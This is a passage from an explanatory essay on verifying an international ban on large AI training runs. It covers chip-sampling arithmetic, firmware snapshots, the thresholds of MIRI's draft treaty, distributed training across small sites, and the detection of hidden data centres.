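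When *D* is more than about 20 and much smaller than *N*, the formula gives approximately 2.3 × N / D. The share of items that inspectors must check then depends only on the number of bad ones. If 1,000 are bad, inspectors must check about 0.23% of the stock, whether it contains one million items or one billion. They can check far fewer items if they accept a lower detection probability. At 50%, a figure the IAEA gives in an example of a fuel inspection, they could check 34 containers instead of 109.

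All of this assumes that inspectors have a complete list, that they recognise a bad item when they see one, and that the owner can't fix the problem after learning which items the inspectors chose. The IAEA's glossary lists ways of making the last two assumptions false, such as borrowing material from another site for an inspection or replacing fuel with dummies.

Baker describes how inspectors could deal with the same tricks in a data centre. Each chip would have a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the declared list, and the operator would have to produce those chips. A rule that chips must stay at a site for some minimum period would stop the operator from claiming that the chosen chips had just left. Inspectors would also count the chips in the server rooms and watch the exits, so that nobody could move undeclared chips from room to room ahead of the count.

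### Applying the rule to the world's chips

Baker used almost the same formula to see whether chip inspections would be affordable. He assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that the world had 2.5 billion suitable chips. He chose such a high number to test whether the method would still be practical after enormous growth. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if the violation took 10,000 chips, and 58,000 if it took 100,000.

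For comparison, Baker reports that the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and estimates that it also examined about 140,000 items in its annual stocktaking. Chip inspections could therefore be a few times more work than nuclear ones, or less. Baker also calculates the cost of interrupting data centres, assuming that each examination takes 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced everything in the world economy, the loss would be 0.006% of world output, compared with about 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He warns that these figures are extremely rough.

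The actual stock is much smaller than 2.5 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The figures below are calculated from that total, counting each H100-equivalent as one chip.

| Chips used in the violation | Chips to examine for a 90% chance | Share of all chips |
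|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,600 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 46,000 | 0.23% |
| 16 | 2.7 million | 13% |

The cluster size in the last row is the threshold at which one draft agreement would require registration. Finding a cluster that small by random sampling would take about 16 times as many examinations as the IAEA's seal checks and stocktaking combined. Finding a cluster of 10,000 chips would take fewer examinations than the IAEA already makes of seals alone.

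H100-equivalents measure computing power, though, while inspectors examine physical chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 800,000 Google-designed chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with the power of 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists about 301,000 units of an older Google chip shipped in late 2024, with the power of only 60,000 H100s. A violator who needs 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4,000 of the newer chips or 50,000 of the older ones. In a stock of 20 million physical chips, inspectors who selected chips with equal probability would have to examine about 11,500 in the first case and 920 in the second. They could avoid this difference by making each chip's probability of selection proportional to its computing power.

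The total is also uncertain and rising fast. In most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the high end is about twice the low end, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock doubles and the violation stays the same size, inspectors have to examine twice as many chips.

A large error in the list of chips that inspectors sample from would matter more than an error in the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its estimate for China. If inspectors worked from a list with the same omission, they could never select a smuggled chip, however large their sample.

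### A forbidden run inside a declared data centre

Checking that chips are present doesn't reveal what they are doing. A data centre could have every declared chip in its rack and use some of them at night for a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to find such a run from records on the chips themselves. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022.)

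Before any inspection, each chip's firmware, the basic software built into it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The snapshot could be a short digital fingerprint that identifies the weights without revealing them. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could assemble a large cluster outside the system.

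Inspectors would then choose chips at random and read their records. For every snapshot, the developer would have to identify the training run it came from and supply the run's details. Inspectors could repeat selected parts of the training to check whether it produced the recorded weights. If the explanation held up, they would know how large the run was and whether it was legal. If the developer could not explain a snapshot, or its explanation failed this check, inspectors would have evidence of an undeclared run.

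A violator can't avoid this by leaving the run out of the site's declarations, because every chip used in the run is likely to have a record of it and inspectors need to find only one. Large runs are easier to catch because they need many chips. The following figures are for 90-day runs and use the number of chips in the run as *D* in the sampling rule. They are again arithmetic, not Shavit's own estimates.

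| Run size | Chips in the run | To examine among 20 million | To examine at one site of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 143,000 | 710 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 14,300 | 70 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 1,400 | Fewer than 10 |

A run ten times larger needs about a tenth of the sampling. If inspectors already suspect one site, they can feasibly detect even the smallest run in the table. If they don't know where to look, they have to examine 143,000 chips every 90 days, or about 580,000 a year.

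That is also Baker's upper figure, but here it is enough to detect a much smaller violation. Ten thousand H100s running for a year perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the violation Baker considered was more than a hundred times larger than a run of 10^24 FLOP. The world's stock of chips is smaller than he assumed by a similar factor, so the two differences cancel out. If inspectors could examine 200 chips on each visit, 580,000 examinations would take 2,900 visits a year. An effort on that scale is expensive but has a precedent, since Baker reports the same number of field inspections for the IAEA in 2019 and 2020.

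A violator does not gain by spreading the run over a longer period either. A run of 10^24 FLOP spread over a year needs only about 79 chips, so inspectors would have to examine around 570,000 of the 20 million chips. But they would have the whole year to do it, so the number of chips they examine per year is almost the same as for the 90-day run.

The duration still matters because the samples in the table give a 90% chance of finding the run only by the time it ends, when the violator may already be copying the model. If inspectors spread the 143,000 examinations evenly over the 90 days, they have only a 54% chance of finding the run within the first 30 days. For a 90% chance by then, they would have to examine 143,000 chips every month, or about 1.7 million a year.

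These calculations assume that each chip in the run has saved at least one snapshot. Shavit's formula includes a correction for chips that haven't. If chips save one snapshot a day on average, at random times, a chip used for three days has a 5% chance of having saved none. For a chip used for 90 days, the chance is practically zero, which is why Baker treats the correction as negligible.

False alarms could be a bigger problem. If inspectors read one snapshot from each of 143,000 chips every 90 days, and honest developers had lost the records for one snapshot in a thousand, the inspectors would find about 143 innocent gaps each time and perhaps one real violation. They would need a way to resolve each case without seizing the developer's secrets.

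### Whether the method would work

Shavit's proposal left several technical problems open. One was how a developer can prove which training run produced a set of weights. Shavit presents this as a new variant of an existing research problem called *proof of learning*. If a developer could invent a convincing history for an illegal model, reading the chip's record would achieve little. The firmware also has to resist tampering by the chip's owner. A violator who could switch off the snapshots on 320 chips would hide a 10^24 FLOP run, and examining more records would not reveal it.

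Baker therefore adds physical inspections, in which experts check a random sample of chips for tampering, along with video surveillance and reports from insiders. He tentatively considers the combination highly reliable. He bases this judgement mostly on the success of comparable methods in nuclear inspections, but chip owners may be able to alter their chips in ways that have no nuclear counterpart. He also says that checking chips while protecting their users' secrets requires further research.

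A later online essay, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, describes a form of training that makes snapshots harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. Generating these attempts can take a large share of the computation, and to an observer it looks much like answering customers' questions. If the chips generating attempts held a copy of a declared model, their snapshots would match a legal model, and only the chips holding the new weights would reveal the run. If those were a tenth of the total, inspectors would have to examine about ten times as many chips as if every chip held them.

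The essay's proposals would restrict what declared chips can do, so that less depends on catching a violator afterwards:

- Operators could have to prove that more than 95% of their computation or memory was busy with approved work, leaving at most 5% for secret attempts.
- Inspectors could have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, before newly trained weights had time to load fully onto the machines that generate the attempts.
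- Inspectors could recompute a data centre's outputs, to reduce the room for hidden messages in them to less than 0.01%.

The essay's author thinks any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current methods, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, if they could find one at all. The guess assumes that AI systems don't greatly speed up the research. It is one person's estimate and has not been tested on a working system.

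Even if the first measure worked perfectly, the unexplained share would be large by the standard of a strict ban. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 5% would equal 5,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

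## A draft ban on training above 10^24 FLOP

The limit of 10^24 FLOP in these calculations comes from a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI development before anyone builds a superintelligence. They define a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds such a system with present methods. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

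The draft has four numerical thresholds:

| What the threshold applies to | Legal threshold | Rule above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Post-training | 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a registered, monitored facility |

*Post-training* is further training of a finished model, for example to make it better at reasoning or writing code. The draft also uses the term for any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.

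A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to open its training code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an official list. The technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, since either would let developers achieve more within the same limits.

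### Reasons for the four numbers

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, as a triggered halt does. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limited computation instead, which is relatively easy to define and measure.

They set the main limit at 10^24 FLOP because they don't expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous using 2025 methods, and because they want to leave room for those methods to improve. The limit is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its parties scrap dozens of warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have.

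The limit on post-training is lower because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The weights of many are freely available, so no treaty could stop people from using them. Scher and colleagues think a treaty could still stop people from modifying them heavily.

Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to train a larger one by accident. Monitoring runs above that size would show the technical body whether small models were becoming more capable despite the restrictions on research.

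The 16-chip limit is a compromise. A higher limit would allow more training on unregistered clusters, while a lower one would affect more individuals and be harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people own that many. Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-chip limit to be challenging to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A footnote in *Article II*, a parallel version of the definitions on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that 16 chips is twice the number the book calls clearly safe, but likely still safe for some time.

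### Who could change them

The technical body would test models trained within the limits and propose changes to the limits if small training runs began to produce more capable models. In an emergency, its director-general could change a training limit or the 16-chip limit immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

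Scher and colleagues see this need for consensus as protection against pressure to weaken the treaty. But as training methods improve, the limits would mostly need tightening, and the same veto would let one country keep a limit that had become too high. It might be better to let an emergency reduction stand until both countries agreed to reverse it, though that would give the director-general a good deal of power.

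### A breach that would matter

Suppose a country secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is twice the legal limit but less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. If the country used the same methods as DeepSeek, the model would give it little that other countries don't already have, so this breach would not be a significant violation.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 66 times the limit. The treaty would let people keep using existing models of this size, so a secret run would have to be larger still, or use better methods, to produce something the world doesn't already have. A country whose best model was much weaker could gain an advantage from a smaller run, but mainly by catching up.

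Scher and colleagues don't say where danger begins, because nobody knows what scale of training would reach it. They write that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. If GPT-5 was not capable enough, the danger point with 2025 methods lay above 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the safety margin was a factor of at least 66, compared with 1.5 in the earlier missile example. But the factor of 66 depends on a judgement about the models of that time, which someone would have to make again for each new generation.

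The draft nevertheless treats even a small breach as grave. It would legally classify any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, and credible evidence of such an attempt could justify sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. The response would have to be proportionate, but a run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would fall into the same legal category as one of 10^27. This is closer to Adelman's demand to detect every violation than to Nitze's standard of military significance.

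Scher and colleagues include this presumption because they think the creation of a single superintelligence anywhere could be irreversible, so they don't want anyone to find out by experiment how far past the limit is safe. But the presumption could make small breaches harder to discover. The draft requires a government to report any illegal run it finds on its own territory, and it might hesitate to report a company's minor breach if the law treated the breach as an attempt to build superintelligence.

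### What could use up the margin

Better training methods are the main threat. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. A factor of 66 would be gone in under four years at that rate, or in a little over ten at the 50% annual improvement that Rahman assumes under the treaty. The restrictions on research are meant to slow this progress, but they are hard to verify, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop an alternative kind of AI.

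Post-training is a threat because it can start from a model already far past the limit. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose weights are public, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 10^23 FLOP would increase that by less than 0.3%, but could improve the model disproportionately if it taught the model to reason better. Scher and colleagues warn that new methods might make post-training much more effective with little notice. Post-training therefore probably takes fewer FLOP than training from scratch to be a significant violation. That supports a lower limit for post-training, although nothing in the draft shows that it should be a tenth of the limit for training.

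Repeated runs use up the margin if their results accumulate. Ten separate models of 10^24 FLOP each may be little more dangerous than the most capable one alone, but ten rounds of post-training on one model could add 10^24 FLOP to it in total. The draft's definitions set the limit for a single run and include no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, so negotiators would need to write one. Many small experiments can also teach developers which methods work, even if none of the resulting models is dangerous.

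People can make an old model more capable without more training, for instance by finding better ways to prompt it, and limits on training computation don't cover this. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to track such discoveries and adjust the thresholds.

### What sixteen chips can do

At the speed used in the earlier calculations, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Dividing each legal threshold by that speed gives the time they would need to reach it:

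- 10^22 FLOP: 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10^23 FLOP: 16 million seconds, or about six months
- 10^24 FLOP: 156 million seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues calculate that an unregistered cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume the chips use lower-precision numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and run at 50% of peak instead of 40%. At either speed, the cluster's owner could easily exceed 10^22 FLOP without permission but would need years to exceed 10^24. The post-training limit is less secure, because the same cluster could reach it in six months, or in 73 days at the faster speed.

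For clusters that already exist when the treaty begins, Scher and colleagues suggest finding the largest first:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^24 FLOP, their assumptions | Days to 10^24 FLOP, slower speed | Suggested deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.9 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 29 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | 289 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | 1,808 | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run, or earlier. This is a stricter rule than the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium metal. (The treaty text is stricter again and gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit.)

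The procedure for handling suspected breaches is too slow to stop a forbidden run on a large cluster. A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself, and another 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council had ordered an inspection. By then, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could have finished a forbidden run. The treaty therefore depends on finding and monitoring clusters of that size before a forbidden run begins.

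A single unregistered cluster could not come near the largest amount of computation known to be safe, since 16 H100s would take more than 300 years to match the computation used for GPT-5. The limit of 16 matters mainly because a violator might combine many such clusters.

### Training spread over many small sites

Chips that train a model together normally exchange enormous amounts of data, which is why developers put them in one building. Newer methods reduce the exchange so much that ordinary internet connections between sites might be enough. The draft forbids combining unregistered clusters for a prohibited run, but inspectors would still have to detect it.

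Rahman, who also works at MIRI, built a simulator to estimate what a violator could achieve in about two years while keeping every site within the 16-chip limit. The table gives his cheapest arrangements. The last column gives the size of a well-designed run in a single data centre that would produce an equally good model.

| Training computation | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one data centre |
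|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Costs rise steeply because splitting the work among more sites wastes more of the computation. About 80% of it is useful with two sites, but only 37% with 34. The first column accounts for this loss. The last column also accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces a violator to train a model too small for the computation spent on it. Rahman considers this correction too pessimistic when the model is only modestly undersized.

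Even the most expensive of these networks would only produce a model equivalent to a 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP run, the estimated size of GPT-4's training run. It would exceed the legal limit a hundredfold without matching GPT-5, so it would probably not be a significant violation if training methods stayed the same. If they became ten times more efficient, the 34-site network could produce a model about as good as GPT-5 for $31 million. A dangerous run requires fewer sites as the safety margin shrinks.

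These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the legal limit. The experiments behind the simulator's main estimates involved at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, and Rahman extends the results to up to 250 times that number. He also assumes the violator has enough good data. He is confident that spread-out training could exceed the legal thresholds but much less certain of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. Two years is also a long time to keep such a project secret, and finishing the same run in six months would take at least four times as many chips.

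### The memory limit

The original 16-chip limit measured only computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay within the limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) therefore extended the registration rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

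Rahman estimates that this would reduce the largest model one site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. MIRI had earlier estimated that the cost would nearly double.

A determined government could afford the extra cost, but it would have more trouble hiding the extra sites. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has an independent 1% chance of discovery during the run and that finding one exposes the others. The chance of catching the network would then be 29% with 34 sites and 82% with five times as many (170).

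The memory limit would not affect the smallest breach, because Rahman's cheapest arrangement for 10^24 FLOP already keeps each site within 1,280 GB. A violator would still need only two sites, with a 2% chance of discovery on the same assumption. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a spread-out run secret, partly because it expects such a run to require tens of thousands of sites. The later estimates are much lower, at about 4,700 sites for 10^26 FLOP and perhaps 170 for 10^25.

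### Other ways to find a scattered run

Rahman uses his own judgement to rate six countermeasures on how well they would work and how much they would burden innocent people.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
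| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A registry helps because scattering a training run across sites wastes computation, so the violator needs more chips and has to keep all of them off the registry. Servers at known locations could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it coded messages, since the delay in the reply limits how far away the chip can be. Existing chips lack this feature, so the checks would work only as newer chips replaced them.

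More sites also require more technicians, any of whom might report the project. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. Investigators could also look for unexplained purchases, since a network able to match Llama 3.1-405B's training computation would need $441 million of hardware.

None of the six measures rates "high" against a state, and the treaty's main purpose is to reassure two powerful states about each other. Rahman thinks a combination of measures would make secret networks detectable again, but the draft's inspection rules weaken that combination. They allow at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, and each needs the council's unanimous approval. While the council has only two members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues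 expect both countries to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well.

Finding one site might not prove a violation either. Unlike an SS-20 under the INF Treaty, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips is legal on its own. Inspectors would have to show that it had been used with others in a forbidden training run. Rahman also warns that some networks could keep training after losing a few sites, and recommends that inspectors visit all suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

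### The cost to harmless work

Such low limits would subject much harmless research to inspection. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Under the draft, three servers with eight H100s each count as a registrable cluster if they are in the same building, so a laboratory could cross the limit by buying its third server. It would then have to admit monitors or move its chips to a registered facility. Those 24 chips could pass 10^22 FLOP in about 12 days. The laboratory would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for every run of that size, and the inspectors could also examine its data. Scher and colleagues themselves describe models at that scale as apparently innocuous.

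They reply that few individuals own so many chips, and that owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The technical body could exempt safe work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Inspectors would have to follow rules against copying private data.

Their more important argument is that waiting would eventually require more intrusive monitoring. Once a dangerous model existed, monitors would have to check what people used AI for as well as what they trained. If methods kept improving, even home computers might become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they consider it wrong to try. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the drawbacks of acting early. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller could accept all their technical claims and still find the drawbacks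 too great.

Raising the registration limit would weaken the ban more than raising the approval threshold. If the registration limit rose from 16 chips to 64, a violator could do the 34-site run with nine sites or fewer, and the chance of discovery in the earlier illustration would fall from 29% to below 9%. Raising the approval threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP would spare laboratories many applications without making hidden sites easier to run. The technical body would lose some early warning of better methods, but it could recover part of that by testing a sample of the smaller models.

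## What size of hidden data centre can be found

To enforce a ban like this one, inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster before it could finish a forbidden run. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, examine how small a facility can be before inspectors lose the ability to find it. (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is a common name for an AI chip.)

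They divide enforcement of any limit on AI hardware into three tasks: stopping monitored data centres from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go only to monitored data centres, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. For each task they look for an *enforcement breaking point*, the amount of computation below which a policy stops working.

The search for hidden chips would probably fail first. At a monitored data centre, inspectors can check every chip, so a lower legal threshold adds sites to cover but doesn't make each chip harder to check. If inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A country might one day build a secret factory for simpler chips,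 but the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

The smaller a hidden data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more ordinary buildings there are to confuse it with. But the search would not have to go on forever, because if inspectors tracked all new chips, hidden sites could use only the chips they had when the agreement began.

### What gives a data centre away

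Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a conspicuous cooling system. The table combines the descriptions in *How to Catch a GPU* with estimates of the power that 100,000 chips need.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Sites that look or behave similarly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Many cooling towers or large chillers | The largest industrial plants |
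| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cryptocurrency mines, factories, large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 chips has an unusually large cooling plant for its building. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. With 1,000 chips, the data centre's rooftop equipment could belong to a hotel. A data centre with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but their pictures also show only the outside, and a government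 can refuse to let them fly over.

Satellite images can show whether a large data centre is under construction or already running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts concluded that one building of an 82 MW data centre was operating, based on coloured traces that its cooling tower fans had left in the image. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* counts 17 cooling units on the roof of a building at a 16 MW site whose shell was unfinished. Inspectors who notice such equipment during construction can act before any chips run.

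Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because it draws almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 MW. Investigators also need the electricity company's cooperation, and a site with its own generator doesn't appear in the company's records.

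The best available test of satellite detection is Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This result only loosely supports a detection threshold of about 10,000 chips. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might also have recognised a site of 5 MW. Four misses are also too few to show that small sites can't be detected, because a program that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false alarm rate for the classifier, and they acknowledge intelligence agencies may have capabilities that published research doesn't reflect. Scher and colleagues, working independently, think intelligence services could probably locate data centres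 of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that finding the large ones could take days or weeks.

The computing power that fits within 10 MW also grows every year. The Lake Mariner site has 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW, or 12,500 per 10 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 10 MW site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 41,000 in three years, with no more cooling equipment on its roof. A treaty that kept new chips out of hidden sites would stop this growth, so negotiators who want to rely on satellites have a reason to conclude one early.

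### When the owner is trying to hide it

Most of the data centres that analysts have found so far belonged to companies with no reason to disguise them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a country tries to hide its data centres, nobody can rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. They say the subject is under-investigated.

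Some ways of hiding a data centre are fairly simple. Chips that train a model together exchange most of their data inside the building, so the owner can disconnect the site from the internet and leave nothing to intercept. The owner can also generate electricity on site. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, more than the roughly 130 MW that 100,000 H100s need.

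Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser studied the extreme case of 100,000 H100-equivalents in steel pods on the seabed in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). They conclude that a government could supply the power through a submarine cable and that seawater would make cooling easier. In open coastal water, the current would spread the heat so widely that satellites would probably not detect it. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating listening device might pick this up from 5 to 20 km away, but it would usually have to be inside the suspect country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound.

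Such a facility would be hard to find once it was running, but it would also be hard to maintain. While Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a facility with 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often have to unplug a connector or clean a fibre by hand, which they can't do in a sealed pod at a depth of 35 metres. A government could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would take a great deal of time and money.

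Building the site would also attract attention. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables that a facility like this needs. Teague and colleagues therefore recommend watching those ships and the shipyards able to make the pods. Surveillance that begins after the cable is laid would be too late to detect the site this way.

They think that a violator would more likely use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Trucks could deliver the chips with other goods, and technicians could come and go without attracting notice. Sensors might pick up vibrations from underground cooling equipment, but investigators have to place them near the site, so the sensors are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a whole country.

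A violator might also hide chips inside a declared data centre. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips would add only about 1% to the power and cooling needs of a legal site with 100,000, so satellite images and electricity bills would be of little use for finding it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants.

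### The same search under different limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which limit training computation. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest limit, 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would forbid training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25.

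The next table shows how long a facility of each size takes to reach each limit at the speed used throughout, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 792 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 289 days |

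Suppose inspectors reliably find any site with 10,000 chips or more, but take a month to do so. That would be good enough to enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP at a single site. A site just too small to detect would need almost eight years to exceed the limit, and one with 100,000 chips would have used only a tenth of the limit when inspectors found it. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-chip site could finish a forbidden run in the month before inspectors found it. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, it could finish ten in that month, and a 1,000-chip site that inspectors never found could finish a dozen in a year.

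A violator could still break the 10^27 limit by linking several sites. Eight sites of just under 10,000 chips each could reach it in about a year if linking them wasted no computation. Since it does waste some, the violator would need somewhat more than eight. But if each site had an independent 20% chance of being discovered during that year, inspectors would have an 83% chance of finding at least one of eight.

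A higher limit is easier to verify partly because it forbids less. A run of 10^27 FLOP is about 15 times larger than the one that produced GPT-5. If danger begins between the two, a country could legally train a dangerous model, and inspectors would have no violation to report. Aguirre's and Miotti's prohibitions would be easier to enforce than a ban at 10^24 FLOP, but they rely on models trained with many times more computation than GPT-5 being safe enough to permit under licence.

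Enforcing the low limit also looks less hopeless if inspectors concentrate on significant violations. Training a model more capable than GPT-5 with 2025 methods would take more than 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would need over six months to do that much computation, and one of 1,000 chips would need over five years. Inspectors could therefore miss many illegal runs at the smaller site without missing a dangerous one. This protection would weaken quickly if training efficiency kept tripling each year. After two years, the 10,000-chip site would need about three weeks and the 1,000-chip site about seven months.

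Two of the proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit anything above 10^19 FLOP per second, and Aguirre anything above 10^20. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15, so these limits correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 chips, which satellites can probably find if nobody disguises them. But both proposals require licences at a hundredth of those speeds, or about 100 and 1,000 chips. The owner of a cluster that small who didn't apply for a licence would have a good chance of going unnoticed.

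### How many chips could be missing

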